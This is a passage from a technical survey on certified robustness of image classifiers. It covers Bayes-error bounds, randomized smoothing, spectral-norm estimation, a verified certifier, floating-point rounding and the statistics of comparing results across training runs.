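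Yang and colleagues blame the training methods. The robust networks they tested did much better on training images than on test images, and dropout, a standard technique against overfitting, narrowed the difference. *Utilizing Class Separation Distance for the Evaluation of Corruption Robustness* (2022) also reports a large gap between theory and practice. On CIFAR-10, training worked best with perturbations less than a fifth as large as the distances between classes would allow.

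### The argument from overlapping classes

Some images have no single correct label, a problem that distances between known images may not reveal. A blurry photograph of an animal from behind could show either a cat or a dog. The Bayes error is the lowest average error rate that any classifier could achieve on such images. If 70% of the animals that produce a given picture are cats, the best answer is "cat", and it is wrong 30% of the time.

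Zhang and Sun (2024), in *Certified Robust Accuracy of Neural Networks Are Bounded due to Bayes Errors*, argue that robustness makes this limit stricter. A robust classifier has to give one label to a whole region around each image, which may include places where another class is more likely. Zhang and Sun model this by spreading each image's label evenly over its region, which blurs the classes together, and they prove that this can never reduce the Bayes error. Their final bound also excludes images too close to the boundary between the blurred classes.

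The argument works well when the distributions are known. On Moons, an artificial dataset with two classes and two input values, blurring at an L-infinity radius of 0.15 raised the Bayes error from 8.54% to 9.24%. The final upper bound on VRA was 85.72%, and a network trained for certification reached 84.24%.

For CIFAR-10, Zhang and Sun calculate an upper limit of 67.49% and compare it with a best published result of 62.84%. Both figures are for an L-infinity radius of 2/255, so the limit does not directly apply to an L2 radius of 36/255.

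The 67.49% limit also depends on an estimate of how CIFAR-10 images are distributed. Zhang and Sun used kernel density estimation, which replaces each known image with a smooth bump of probability and adds the bumps together. If the bumps are wide, those from different classes overlap even where there are no known images. In Yang and colleagues' measurements, the closest CIFAR-10 training images with different labels were 0.212 apart in L-infinity, 27 times the radius of 2/255. If the known images were the whole distribution, the classes would not overlap even after blurring, and the limit would be 100%. The 67.49% therefore comes from the shape of the bumps, and 5,000 images per class are very few for estimating a distribution in 3,072 dimensions.

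The formula for the final bound also seems to rule out scores that are achievable. Suppose the data consist of two images on a line, one from each class, 2.5ε apart. A boundary halfway between them is 1.25ε from each, so a classifier can be correct and robust on both. The formula blurs the classes twice, which makes them overlap in the middle, and as printed it gives an unavoidable error of 25%.

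Existing results also suggest that 67.49% is too low as a guide to L2 scores. In another of their bounds, Zhang and Sun convert between norms by matching volumes, which turns 2/255 into an L2 radius of about 54/255. The largest LipNeXt that Hu and colleagues tested on CIFAR-10, L32W2896, has a VRA of 81.7% at 36/255 and 68.6% at 72/255 when trained with generated data. It therefore exceeds 67.49% even at a radius larger than 54/255. This doesn't disprove the original limit, because regions of equal volume can differ in difficulty, but it gives little reason to expect a similar limit at 36/255.

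Zhang and Sun answer the objection that the classes are far apart by arguing that photographs lose information, and they point out that human annotators disagreed on the labels of more than a third of CIFAR-10 images. However, the benchmark compares each prediction with one recorded label. A classifier could match all 10,000 recorded labels by luck or by memorising them, so uncertainty about the right label limits only the score we should expect from a classifier that has never seen them.

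*How Does Bayes Error Limit Probabilistic Robust Accuracy* (2024) extends the argument to classifiers that may fail on a small part of the region around each image. The limit for these classifiers is looser and corresponds to full robustness within a much smaller region.

Uncertain labels alone would still allow a fairly high score. Zhang and Sun estimate the ordinary Bayes error of CIFAR-10 and FashionMNIST, a dataset of clothing images, at between 3.1% and 5.2%. Even at 5.2%, clean accuracy could reach about 95%. VRA could in principle come close to that, since the closest CIFAR-10 classes are ten times as far apart as a radius of 36/255 requires. L32W2896 reaches a VRA of 81.7% at that radius, about 13 points below 95%.

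## What makes a certificate deterministic, and when the guarantee fails

Every VRA quoted so far depends on its certificates being correct. Unlike those of randomized smoothing, a deterministic certificate has no built-in chance of error, and certifying the same image twice gives the same radius. But its proof is about exact numbers, while a computer can only approximate most Lipschitz constants and rounds nearly every result. Some of these errors can make a certified radius too large.

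### Certifying by majority vote

Randomized smoothing works with any classifier. It certifies the majority vote of the classifier's predictions on noisy copies of an image. The noise in each colour value follows a normal distribution, and the designer chooses its standard deviation, σ (sigma).

Suppose that, over all possible noisy copies, the winning class would get a share p_A of the votes and the runner-up a share p_B. Gao, Hou and colleagues (2024), in *Certified Robustness for Deep Equilibrium Models via Serialized Random Smoothing*, give the certified radius as

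R = (σ/2) · (Φ⁻¹(p_A) − Φ⁻¹(p_B))

Here Φ⁻¹ converts a share into a position on the normal curve, measured in standard deviations, so 50% becomes 0 and 99% becomes 2.33. Evaluators usually assume the worst case, in which the runner-up gets all the remaining votes. Then p_B is 1 − p_A, and the radius simplifies to σ · Φ⁻¹(p_A).

The evaluator can't classify infinitely many copies, so they classify a sample of N copies and calculate a lower bound on p_A, which has a probability of at most α (alpha) of being too high. Gao and colleagues follow the customary protocol, with noise levels of 0.12, 0.25, 0.50 and 1.00 and an α of 0.001, and use 10,000 copies per image. The table applies these settings to invented vote counts at a noise level of 0.50.

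| Votes for the winner, out of 10,000 | Lower bound on p_A | Certified radius |
|---|---|---|
| 10,000 | 99.93% | 1.60 |
| 9,900 | 98.7% | 1.11 |
| 9,000 | 89.0% | 0.61 |
| 6,000 | 58.5% | 0.11 |
| 5,100 | 49.5% | none |

In the last row the lower bound is below half, so another class might be the true winner. The method then abstains, giving no label, and the image counts as a failure.

The first row shows the largest radius that 10,000 copies can certify at this noise level, even if the vote is unanimous. With 100,000 copies, the limit would be only about 1.91. Gao and colleagues report certified accuracy at radii in steps of 0.25, and at a noise level of 0.50 their CIFAR-10 tables stop at 1.5, just below the limit for 10,000 copies. A radius of 1 is the only one of the benchmark's four radii that falls on one of these steps.

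The smoothed network is a deep equilibrium model, which applies the same layer repeatedly until its output stops changing. On one A100 GPU, a standard smoothed version took 12.89 seconds to certify a CIFAR-10 image and 88.33 seconds to certify an ImageNet image. At the CIFAR-10 rate, certifying all 10,000 test images would take about 36 hours. GloRo certified the same test set in 0.4 seconds, though with a different network and hardware. The computing time is one reason why papers on smoothing often certify only a subset of the test images.

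### The same radius, different claims

Smoothing's certified accuracy and LipNeXt's VRA describe different things, even if a table lists them under the same heading. On ImageNet at a radius of 1, Gao and colleagues report a certified accuracy of 33% with smoothing, while the largest LipNeXt has a VRA of 22.4%.

The 33% applies to an ideal classifier that takes a vote over infinitely many noisy copies. Anyone who uses the method has to estimate that vote from a sample, so a prediction can differ from the ideal classifier's. The 22.4% applies to the network people would run in practice.

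The chance of error also applies to each image separately. With an α of 0.001, we expect at most ten false certificates among 10,000 images, which could raise the score by about 0.1 points. The error rate therefore accounts for almost none of the gap between the two figures. It matters more to someone who certifies a million photographs, since up to a thousand of the certificates could be false.

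The statistical guarantee also has conditions, one of which is that the votes are independent. The faster method that Gao and colleagues propose breaks this condition, because it starts the computation for each noisy copy from the result for the previous copy. This saves many steps because the copies are similar. But if the computation stopped too early, later votes could repeat earlier ones, and in the extreme case 10,000 votes would carry no more information than one.

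To correct for this, they rerun a random sample of the copies in full, estimate how many of the winner's votes would have been different, and discard that share of the votes before calculating the radius. The corrected method certified a CIFAR-10 image in 2.55 seconds, about five times as fast as the slower method, and its certified accuracy was within one point of the slower method's at every radius.

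Gao and colleagues put their comparison with deterministic methods in an appendix and call the results "not entirely comparable", even though the smoothing certificates hold with a probability close to 100%. A table that combines both kinds of certificate can still be useful if it marks the smoothing results as probabilistic, because smoothing works with almost any network and can certify large radii. Such a table can't show that one Lipschitz-bounded design is better than another.

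### Estimating a layer's stretch from below

If the bound on a network's Lipschitz constant is too low, the certified radii are too large. For many networks that bound is a product of spectral norms, and no formula gives the exact spectral norm of a large matrix, so evaluators have to approximate it iteratively.

The usual method is power iteration. It starts with a random vector, multiplies it by MᵀM (the layer's matrix M followed by its transpose), rescales the result to length 1, and repeats. Each round turns the vector towards the direction that M stretches most. The estimate is the factor by which M stretches the current vector.

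Tobler, Syeda and Murray (2025), in *A Formally Verified Robustness Certifier for Neural Networks (Extended Version)*, point out that this estimate approaches the spectral norm from below. The spectral norm is the largest stretch of any vector, and the estimate is the stretch of one particular vector, so it can equal the norm but never exceed it. If the starting vector is perpendicular to the most-stretched direction, which is rare, the estimate may never reach the spectral norm.

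Gram iteration, introduced by Delattre and colleagues in 2023, computes upper bounds that approach the spectral norm. It uses the Frobenius norm, the square root of the sum of a matrix's squared entries, which is easy to calculate and never smaller than the spectral norm. The Frobenius norm alone is a loose bound. In *Lipschitz-Based Robustness Certification Under Floating-Point Execution*, Murray (2026) found that such simple formulas overestimated the norms of hidden layers in his test networks by a factor of 4 to 16. Multiplied over all the layers, the overestimate grew to a factor of between ten thousand and ten billion.

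Gram iteration improves the bound by replacing M with MᵀM and repeating the step on the result. Each replacement squares the spectral norm and makes the largest stretch dominate the others, so the Frobenius norm gets closer to the spectral norm. After n rounds, the evaluator takes the Frobenius norm and then applies the square root n times. The result is an upper bound on the original spectral norm, however early the evaluator stops.

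The table compares the two methods on a 2×2 matrix that leaves horizontal distances unchanged and multiplies vertical ones by 0.9, so its spectral norm is exactly 1. Power iteration starts from the vector (1, 3), which is mostly vertical, while the direction it needs to find is horizontal. The product columns show the bound each method gives for a network with ten such layers, where the correct bound is also 1.

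| Rounds | Power iteration | Product of ten | Gram iteration | Product of ten |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.910 | 0.39 | 1.345 | 19.4 |
| 1 | 0.915 | 0.41 | 1.134 | 3.53 |
| 3 | 0.929 | 0.48 | 1.011 | 1.11 |
| 5 | 0.949 | 0.59 | 1.000 | 1.00 |
| 10 | 0.989 | 0.89 | 1.000 | 1.00 |

After five rounds, power iteration's estimate of a layer's spectral norm is about 5% too low. If each of ten layers has this error, the network's Lipschitz bound, which is the product of the estimates, is 0.95¹⁰, or about 0.60, of its correct value. Every certified radius is then about 67% too large.

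An image with a correct radius of 0.085 would therefore pass at 36/255 (about 0.141), and the score reported at 36/255 would be the VRA at about 21.6/255. For a network with GloRo's CIFAR-10 scores (77.0% clean, 58.4% at 36/255), linear interpolation gives a reported score of about 66%, more than seven points too high.

Some layers are even more sensitive to this error. The CPL layer, from a 2022 paper by Meunier and colleagues, divides part of its output by the square of an estimated spectral norm to make the layer 1-Lipschitz. If the estimate is 5% too low, that part is 11% too large, and the layer can stretch distances by up to 22%. AOL and SLL layers avoid the problem because they rescale their weights with sums of matrix entries, which a computer can calculate without iterating.

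Stopping power iteration early can therefore change a VRA by several points, but evaluators can avoid most of the error by running hundreds of rounds after training. This takes little computation because each round only multiplies a matrix by a vector. Tobler and colleagues measured how much error remained in practice by comparing GloRo's published code with their own certifier.

### A formally verified certifier

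Tobler and colleagues wrote their certifier in Dafny, a programming language whose tools check a proof that a program meets its specification. Unlike a proof on paper, this kind of proof covers the code that evaluates a formula as well as the formula itself.

The program first calculates an upper bound on how fast the difference between each pair of class scores can change, using the pairwise formula for the last layer and Gram iteration for the others. It works with exact fractions. When it shortens them to save time, it adds the largest possible error to the bound, and it never underestimates a square root.

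The program comes with a proof that if it certifies an output at some radius, every input within that radius of the original gets the same label. The proof assumes a few standard facts about matrices without proving them. It also assumes that the network has only dense layers with ReLU activations, has no bias terms, and computes in exact arithmetic.

GloRo's published code had three flaws that could let it certify images that were not robust. A programming error in power iteration could make the Lipschitz bound too low for networks with very small weights. A second programming error, in the code that compares class scores, affected a special kind of output. Rounding could also turn a tiny Lipschitz constant into zero. The two programming errors were reported to GloRo's developers.

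To show how serious the first fault could be, they altered an ordinary MNIST network to trigger it, which produced the false 98.42% mentioned earlier. They then found adversarial examples within a radius of 1.58 for 8,682 of the certified test images, so the network's true robust accuracy was at most about 13%.

They also trained three networks with GloRo's method and did not tamper with them. The table compares the VRA from the verified certifier with the VRA from GloRo's code.

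| Dataset | Radius | Verified VRA | GloRo's code | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MNIST | 0.3 | 95.40 | 95.41 | 0.01 |
| Fashion MNIST | 0.25 | 79.54 | 79.57 | 0.03 |
| CIFAR-10 | 0.141 | 35.95 | 36.17 | 0.22 |

The verified bound on the Lipschitz constant can't be too low, so the verified VRA can't be too high for a network in exact arithmetic. GloRo's code can therefore overstate VRA by no more than the difference in the last column, which is at most 22 images on CIFAR-10. Part of that difference may come from the verified bound being slightly too high.

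These results give no reason to think that GloRo's published scores are wrong by several points, but they do not prove the scores right. Tobler and colleagues tested their own dense networks, and their certifier does not yet handle the convolutional networks in the benchmark tables. Their best CIFAR-10 result is also far below the 78.1% that they cite as the best unverified VRA at this radius.

The finding matters more for networks that someone else supplies, because their weights may trigger a fault in the code that computed the reported VRA. Users therefore can't rely on a high reported VRA, even if the method is sound. Readers face a milder version of this problem with any published score, since no organiser reruns the benchmark. Releasing the weights lets other people recalculate the bound from above.

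With exact fractions, calculating the bounds for the CIFAR-10 network took 19 hours, although certifying each output afterwards took about 8 milliseconds. Murray has since adapted Gram iteration to ordinary 64-bit arithmetic, tracking the rounding errors and adding them to the bound. This cuts the calculation from tens of hours to minutes.

Tobler and colleagues conclude that GloRo's code is good enough for training, but that a verified certifier should check the finished network in safety-critical uses. This makes sense because a slightly wrong bound during training only changes which network is produced, while a wrong bound in the final check can make the robustness claim false.

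### Layers that are only nearly orthogonal

A network made of orthogonal layers doesn't need an estimate of the spectral norm as long as training keeps the matrices orthogonal, but some training methods keep them only approximately orthogonal.

One way to make an orthogonal matrix starts with a skew-symmetric matrix A, in which each entry is the negative of its mirror image across the diagonal. The matrix exponential of A is always orthogonal. It is an endless sum:

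exp(A) = I + A + A²/2 + A³/6 + A⁴/24 + …

where I is the identity matrix. A computer has to stop somewhere, and the shortened sum is not quite orthogonal. In two dimensions, exp(A) is a rotation by some angle θ, measured in radians. If the sum stops after A²/2, the result also stretches every vector by a factor of √(1 + θ⁴/4). For a rotation of 1 radian (about 57 degrees), that is 12%. Continuing to the sixth power reduces it to about 0.015%.

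LipNeXt uses such shortened sums, but only for the small change that each training step makes to a matrix. Hu and colleagues stop after A²/2 only when the Frobenius norm of A is below 0.05. The largest angle is then about 0.035 radians, and the extra stretch is at most two parts in ten million. If an epoch (one pass through the training data) had 200 steps and every step stretched the same direction by this maximum, the total stretch would be 0.004%. For larger changes they keep more terms, and stopping after the third or fourth power shrinks vectors slightly.

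Small errors could still build up over a long training run, so at the end of every epoch Hu and colleagues replace each matrix with the nearest exactly orthogonal one. With that correction, the error from shortening the sum is far too small to change a VRA noticeably.

The risk is greater in SOC, an older design that builds orthogonal convolutions from the same sum, because A describes the whole layer in SOC and need not be small. Hu and colleagues say that SOC usually needs more terms to stay orthogonal, which adds computation and possibly numerical error. They do not say how large the error is, so its effect on SOC's published VRA is unknown. An evaluator could measure it by computing an upper bound on the norm of the finished layer.

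### What happens at the edge of the image

A convolution calculates each output from a small patch of the image, and at the edge, part of that patch lies outside the image. Circular padding fills in the missing values from the opposite edge, while zero padding uses zeros.

Hu and colleagues prove that, under circular padding, a convolution that treats each channel separately preserves all distances only if it just shifts the image and possibly reverses its sign. The result does not hold for zero padding, where a shift pushes one row or column off the edge and replaces it with zeros, so two images that differed only there become identical.

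Discarding values does not invalidate a certificate, because it can bring two images closer together but never move them farther apart, so the shift remains 1-Lipschitz. In LipNeXt, zero padding at first worked better than circular padding. Hu and colleagues suspected this was because the network could use the zeros to locate the edges. When they gave the network position information directly, circular padding worked better.

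The certificate can fail if the evaluator calculates a layer's norm for one kind of padding but runs the network with another. For example, a layer that subtracts from each pixel its left neighbour has a norm of 1.732 on a row of three pixels with circular padding, and 1.802 with zero padding. Using the circular norm for the zero-padded layer would make the certified radii about 4% too large. This problem disappears for the same layer on a row of 32 pixels, because the circular norm is 2 and the zero-padded norm is slightly less. A mismatch should therefore have a much smaller effect on images as wide as those in the benchmark, but the size of the effect depends on the layer.

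### Rounding in the certificate and in the network

Most networks calculate in floating-point arithmetic, which rounds each number to a fixed number of significant digits. A proof that assumes exact arithmetic doesn't cover this rounding. *Getting a-Round Guarantees* (Jin, Ohrimenko and Rubinstein, 2022) showed that rounding can make a calculated radius larger than the true one, and that adversarial examples can exist at distances between the two.

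In one test, researchers found an adversarial example for an MNIST image, then used a verification program to try to certify the image at exactly that example's distance. A correct program should never issue a certificate in this case, but this one did for 1,531 of 9,671 images, or about 16%, on an ordinary small network. Randomized smoothing had the same weakness, because its stated chance of error accounts for sampling but not rounding.

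Jin and colleagues tested each image right at the distance of a known adversarial example, where the smallest error matters. The benchmark tests all images at the same radius, and few of them have a certified radius close enough to that radius for such an error to matter. The 16% therefore doesn't mean that a VRA could be wrong by 16 points.

A rough calculation suggests that rounding error would wrongly certify very few images. LipNeXt L32W2048's certified accuracy falls 14.4 points between radii of 36/255 and 72/255, which is 1,440 images over a distance of 0.141. If rounding made each radius too large by one part in a million, about 0.001 images would be expected to pass wrongly at 36/255.

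Jin and colleagues recommend interval arithmetic, in which the computer stores a lower and an upper limit for each number, rounding the lower limit down and the upper limit up. The lower limit of the radius is then safe to report. They warn against subtracting a small safety amount from each radius instead, because the error depends on the data and the model, and it reached about 1,000 for a specially constructed linear classifier. Interval arithmetic stopped all their attacks on linear classifiers, but they did not test it on Lipschitz-bounded networks.

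Murray did, and he looked at rounding in the network as well as in the certificate. A network in floating-point arithmetic has no Lipschitz constant in the strict sense, because two almost identical inputs can round to outputs a fixed step apart. He therefore keeps the Lipschitz constant of the exact network and adds an allowance for rounding. For each rival class, the calculated margin must satisfy

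margin > K · ε + E₁ + E₂

where K is the Lipschitz constant of the difference between the two scores. E₁ limits the effect of rounding at the image itself, and E₂ limits it at every other point in the ball.

Murray applied this test to Tobler and colleagues' three networks, run in float32, the common 32-bit format. He also tried a version that reduces the allowance by running the network in 64-bit arithmetic to measure part of the rounding error.

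| Dataset | VRA in exact arithmetic | VRA with the full allowance | VRA with measured errors |
|---|---|---|---|
| MNIST | 95.40 | 95.17 | 95.31 |
| Fashion MNIST | 79.54 | 78.47 | 79.08 |
| CIFAR-10 | 35.95 | 16.96 | 27.52 |

The allowance lowers VRA by about a point or less on the first two datasets but removes more than half of it on CIFAR-10. Murray attributes the difference to the length of the image vector, because rounding errors grow with it. His CIFAR-10 images are on average about 207 times as long as the radius. On handwritten characters from EMNIST, where the ratio is only 35, a network with the same architecture lost less than a point.

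Murray also searched for test images that the exact-arithmetic certifier accepts but that have an adversarial example within the standard radius when the network runs in float32. He found none for the three networks. Certificates failed for some specially chosen inputs, but only at radii of about two millionths or less. The 19-point drop on CIFAR-10 therefore seems to come mostly from worst-case allowances that are much larger than the actual errors.

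So the published VRAs apply to idealised networks with exact arithmetic. For naturally trained networks in float32, nothing suggests that rounding visibly changes the scores, but proving this can lower them by many points. The proof is necessary for networks from an untrusted source. When Murray altered the weights to amplify rounding errors, the exact-arithmetic certifier issued false certificates for 24 MNIST, 204 Fashion MNIST and 370 CIFAR-10 test images at the standard radii. The alterations reduced clean accuracy by less than two points. His own certifier accepted none of those images.

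Murray checked his theory with a proof assistant, but his experiments used ordinary Python code that has no such proof. The theory also covers only dense networks, so it does not yet apply directly to the leading entries on the benchmark.

### Low-precision training

The evidence about float32 may not carry over to lower-precision formats. Murray's method certified no images in float16, which keeps 11 significant binary digits, compared with 24 in float32. In float16, he found false certificates for specially chosen inputs at radii up to about 0.009, or 2.3/255.

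Hu and colleagues train LipNeXt in bfloat16, which keeps only 8 significant binary digits. They present this as an advantage because it speeds up the training of large networks. LiResNet, which uses power iteration, sometimes overflowed when they trained it in bfloat16 on ImageNet, so they used float32 for it.

Training in bfloat16 does not by itself weaken a certificate. The certificate depends on the finished weights, which an evaluator can convert to a higher-precision format before checking them. *LipNeXt* does not state in its main text which format Hu and colleagues used to certify their networks.

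The choice could make a small difference. Between 1 and 2, neighbouring bfloat16 numbers are about 0.008 apart, so rounding two scores in that range can change the margin by up to 0.008. A certificate at 36/255 needs a margin of about 0.2. Given how quickly L32W2048's certified accuracy falls as the radius grows, roughly 50 or 60 of the 10,000 test images would be close enough to the threshold to pass by mistake, and a similar number could fail by mistake. These errors would largely cancel, so the VRA would probably change by much less than half a point.

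Rounding the weights could matter more, because it makes the matrices slightly less orthogonal and the errors multiply across layers. If each of 32 layers had a norm of 1.002 instead of 1, the bound for the whole network would be 1.066, and radii calculated with a constant of 1 would be up to 6.6% too large. For L32W2048, this would add about 0.7 points to the VRA at 36/255. That is less than the two-point gap between the two sizes of LipNeXt at this radius, but more than the smaller model's 0.6-point lead over BRONet. Gram iteration on the stored weights in 64-bit arithmetic would show whether the norms are that far from 1.

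## Averages over training runs and the size of chance differences

Random numbers set a network's starting weights, the order of its training images, and the crops and flips that vary each image. The computer derives all these numbers from one starting value, the seed. Training the same design with a new seed produces a different network, usually with a slightly different VRA. The smaller LipNeXt's lead of 0.6 points over BRONet on CIFAR-10 could therefore come from a lucky run instead of a better design. It could also come from the choice of test images, since both networks' scores would change with another set of 10,000 photographs.

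### What an average over runs describes

Researchers average over runs by training one configuration from several seeds and reporting the mean VRA of the finished networks. Suppose five seeds give VRAs of 70.2%, 70.9%, 70.5%, 71.1% and 70.3%. The mean is 70.6%, and the standard deviation, roughly the distance of a typical run from the mean, is 0.39 points. The mean would vary less between sets of five seeds than the VRA of a single run varies between seeds. Its standard error, the typical size of that variation, is 0.39/√5, or 0.17 points.

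The best run's score and the score of one run's last checkpoint can both be mistaken for this mean. The best run scores 71.1%, but the best score tends to rise as researchers try more seeds. The last checkpoint, which is the final saved copy of a run's weights, gives only one of the five results.

An average over radii combines one network's scores on easy and hard tests. On CIFAR-10, LipNeXt L32W2048 averages 58.4% over the three radii and the smaller L32W1024 averages 58.8%, although the larger network leads at 36/255. An average over datasets combines scores on different tasks. At 36/255, L32W2048 averages 50.8% over the datasets, far from its 73.2% on CIFAR-10 and 35.0% on Tiny-ImageNet. Neither average measures how much the result would change with a new seed.

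Each certificate applies to only one trained network, so a mean VRA describes the training method rather than any particular network. Suppose an image has a certified radius of 0.17 in four of the five networks and 0.12 in the fifth. The average radius is 0.16, which is above 36/255 (about 0.141), but the fifth network has no certificate for the image at 36/255. The mean is the relevant score for someone choosing a method to train a new network, but someone picking a trained network to use needs that network's own VRA.

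### Runs and spreads in the papers

In *Orthogonalizing Convolutional Layers with the Cayley Transform*, Trockman and Kolter (2021) built orthogonal convolutions with a matrix formula, the Cayley transform. They trained each type of layer five times in the same small network and reported the mean and standard deviation. Singla and Feizi (2021), who introduced SOC in *Skew Orthogonal Convolutions*, reported one figure for each configuration. Hu and colleagues did not report the number of runs or the spread for LipNeXt.

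| Results | Runs behind each figure | Spread | Choice of settings or checkpoint |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cayley, main comparison | 5 | standard deviation | learning rate with the best test accuracy |
| Cayley, ResNet9 under attack | 3 | standard deviation | same rule |
| SOC, 5 to 40 layers | one figure per configuration | none | 200 epochs for every network |
| LipNeXt | not stated | none | recipe of an earlier network, checkpoint rule not stated |

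The next table gives the mean ± standard deviation over five runs on CIFAR-10 for the Cayley layer and some of its competitors.

| Layer | Clean accuracy | VRA at 36/255 |
|---|---|---|
| Cayley | 75.33 ± 0.41 | 59.16 ± 0.36 |
| Cayley, Lipschitz bound set to 0.85 | 74.35 ± 0.33 | 59.99 ± 0.40 |
| RKO (orthogonalises a reshaped kernel) | 74.47 ± 0.28 | 57.50 ± 0.17 |
| CRKO (RKO with the Cayley transform) | 73.92 ± 0.27 | 57.48 ± 0.34 |
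| OSSN (divides by the largest stretch) | 71.69 ± 0.34 | 55.71 ± 0.57 |

The standard deviations of VRA range from 0.17 to 0.57 points, but five runs are too few to estimate a standard deviation precisely. A measured value of 0.36 is compatible with a true value from about 0.2 to 1.0. Pooling the five rows gives a more precise estimate of 0.39 points.

Cayley's mean VRA is 1.66 points above RKO's. The standard error of that difference is √((0.36² + 0.17²)/5), or 0.18 points, so the lead is about nine standard errors, which chance would almost never produce. The means of RKO and CRKO differ by 0.02 points, which is no evidence that either layer is better.

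A layer with higher VRA is not necessarily better, even when the difference is not due to chance. Lowering the Lipschitz bound to 0.85 raised Cayley's VRA by 0.83 points, more than three standard errors, but lowered its clean accuracy by 0.98 points. Trockman and Kolter therefore count a layer as meaningfully better only if it improves both scores. A layer that improves only one may just be at a different point on the same trade-off.

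By that rule, Cayley ranks ahead of BCOP, an older orthogonal convolution with a mean VRA of 58.29% and a clean accuracy of 75.11%. But Cayley's lead in clean accuracy is only 0.22 points, which is less than its standard error of 0.25. The runs support a higher VRA for Cayley much better than a higher clean accuracy.

Without repeated runs, a series of related networks can give some idea of the spread. On CIFAR-100, SOC networks with 10, 15, 20, 25, 30, 35 and 40 layers have VRAs of 29.39%, 28.79%, 29.18%, 28.59%, 28.74%, 28.31% and 27.98%. The scores fall overall, but not at every step. If VRA changes smoothly with depth, these ups and downs are mostly chance, and comparing each score with its neighbours gives a standard deviation of roughly 0.3 points. This is close to the Cayley figures, though seven networks allow only a crude estimate.

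Errors in the certificates can't explain the zigzag. *Skew Orthogonal Convolutions* shows that cutting SOC's sum to the 12 terms used for evaluation causes an error of at most 2.4 millionths per layer. Even over 40 layers, the error is far too small to change a VRA visibly.

In the same series, SOC has a higher VRA than BCOP in 15 of 16 comparisons across eight depths and two datasets, and it leads by 15.5 points at 40 layers on CIFAR-10. The exception is the five-layer network on CIFAR-100, where BCOP leads by 0.85 points. A single run is enough to show that BCOP does badly in deep networks, but five seeds would help to settle whether SOC or BCOP is better at five layers.

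### The error from a finite test set

A VRA of 70.6% on CIFAR-10 means that 7,060 of the 10,000 test images passed. This figure has sampling error only when we use it to predict the pass rate on new images from the same source.

If each test image is an independent draw with probability p of passing, the standard error of the share that passes is

√(p(1 − p)/n)

For BRONet, p is 0.706 and n is 10,000, so the standard error is 0.0046, or 0.46 percentage points. A score lies within 1.96 standard errors of the long-run rate about 95% of the time. For BRONet, the range within 1.96 standard errors of the measured 70.6% is 69.7% to 71.5%.

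All three datasets have 10,000 scored images, so this standard error is at most 0.5 points, which it reaches when half the images pass. Hu and colleagues point out that most studies of randomized smoothing certify at most 1,000 test images, which makes the error larger. At a certified accuracy of 70.6%, the standard error on 1,000 images is 1.4 points.

### Two networks on the same images

LipNeXt L32W1024 has a VRA of 71.2%, inside BRONet's range. The test set may still be enough to distinguish them, because both networks were evaluated on the same images. An unusually easy test set would raise both scores and leave their difference almost unchanged.

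A paired comparison uses this fact. Give an image a value of +1 if only LipNeXt passes it, −1 if only BRONet does, and 0 if both pass or both fail. The average of these values is the difference D between the two VRAs. If the networks disagree on a share q of the images, the average squared value is q, and the variance of the values is q − D². The standard error of the difference is therefore

√((q − D²)/n)

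Suppose the networks disagree on 10% of the images, or 1,000. To lead by 60 images, LipNeXt must succeed on 530 of these and fail on 470. The formula gives a standard error of 0.32 points, so the lead of 0.6 points is 1.9 standard errors. If the networks were equally good, each disagreement would be like a coin toss, and a gap of at least 60 images in either direction would occur about 6% of the time.

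The 10% is an assumption, because the published tables give only totals. The result depends strongly on it.

| Images on which the networks disagree | Standard error of the difference | Lead of 0.6 points, in standard errors |
|---|---|---|
| 2% | 0.14 | 4.2 |
| 5% | 0.22 | 2.7 |
| 10% | 0.32 | 1.9 |
| 20% | 0.45 | 1.3 |
| 41% | 0.64 | 0.9 |

The last row assumes that the networks pass and fail images independently of each other. Real networks probably agree much more often, since some images are hard for all of them. If researchers published each network's certified radius for every test image, anyone could count how often the networks agree instead of assuming independence. Researchers already compute these radii to get the VRA.

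### Adding the variation between runs

The paired error applies to two trained networks. To compare the designs, we also have to allow for variation between random seeds. If LipNeXt and BRONet each have a standard deviation of 0.39 points between runs, as the small Cayley networks and their competitors did, the difference between one run of each has a standard deviation of √2 × 0.39, or 0.55 points.

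The paired error already includes part of this variation. Two runs of the same design also pass different images, so some of the spread between runs comes from chance in which images are in the test set. Treating the two errors as independent gives √(0.55² + 0.32²), or 0.64 points, which counts that part twice. The right figure should lie between 0.55 and 0.64, so LipNeXt's lead is about one standard error. Two equally good designs would differ by at least that much in roughly a third of such comparisons.

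The spread could be smaller for larger networks. Trockman and Kolter also trained a residual network, ResNet9, three times with each of four types of layer. Its clean accuracy had standard deviations of 0.12 to 0.18 points, but they report no VRA for it. If LipNeXt and BRONet varied by 0.15 points between runs, the lead of 0.6 would be at least 1.6 standard errors.

The evidence for LipNeXt is much stronger elsewhere in the table. L32W1024 leads BRONet by 2.0 points at 72/255 and 3.4 points at 108/255 on CIFAR-10, and by 3.0 points at 36/255 on Tiny-ImageNet. Each of these leads is at least three standard errors, even using the larger standard error of 0.64. Chance is therefore unlikely to explain LipNeXt's overall advantage, though it could easily explain the 0.6-point difference alone.

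The results at the three radii usually come from one network, so we shouldn't count them as three separate confirmations. One lucky run can raise every score in the row. Hu and colleagues compare two activation functions, MinMax and their own β-Abs with β set to 0.5, which they argue can express the same functions. β-Abs scores 0.2 or 0.3 points higher in all eight columns. These columns report clean accuracy and three VRAs on each of two datasets, so they may come from only two pairs of networks. Gaps of that size could be due to chance or to a difference in how easily the two versions train.

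Without the module that moves information between neighbouring pixels, LipNeXt L32W2048 drops from 73.2% to 53.6% on CIFAR-10, too large a drop for any plausible variation between runs to explain. Without the correction that makes its matrices exactly orthogonal after every epoch, it drops by 0.9 points, or about 1.6 standard errors if the standard deviation between runs is 0.39 points. A drop of 0.8 points on CIFAR-100 makes a real effect more likely.

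More runs would make smaller differences detectable. Using five runs per design instead of one reduces the seed error of a difference from 0.55 to 0.25 points. Detecting a true difference of 0.3 points at two standard errors would take about 14 runs of each version, which is feasible for a small network but requires a lot of compute for one with 256 million parameters. Extra seeds also can't remove all the error from the test set, since every run is evaluated on the same 10,000 images.

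### Choosing settings on the test images

Researchers try many settings before they report a result. If they pick the setting with the highest test score and report that score, it will tend to overstate how well the setting performs, because the highest score is likely to be partly due to chance.

In the simplest case, all the settings are equally good and their scores differ only by chance. The table shows how far, on average, the best score exceeds the true mean when runs are independent and have a standard deviation of 0.39 points.

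| Equally good options tried | Average upward bias, in points |
|---|---|
| 1 | 0 |
| 2 | 0.22 |
| 5 | 0.45 |
| 10 | 0.60 |
| 20 | 0.73 |
| 100 | 0.98 |

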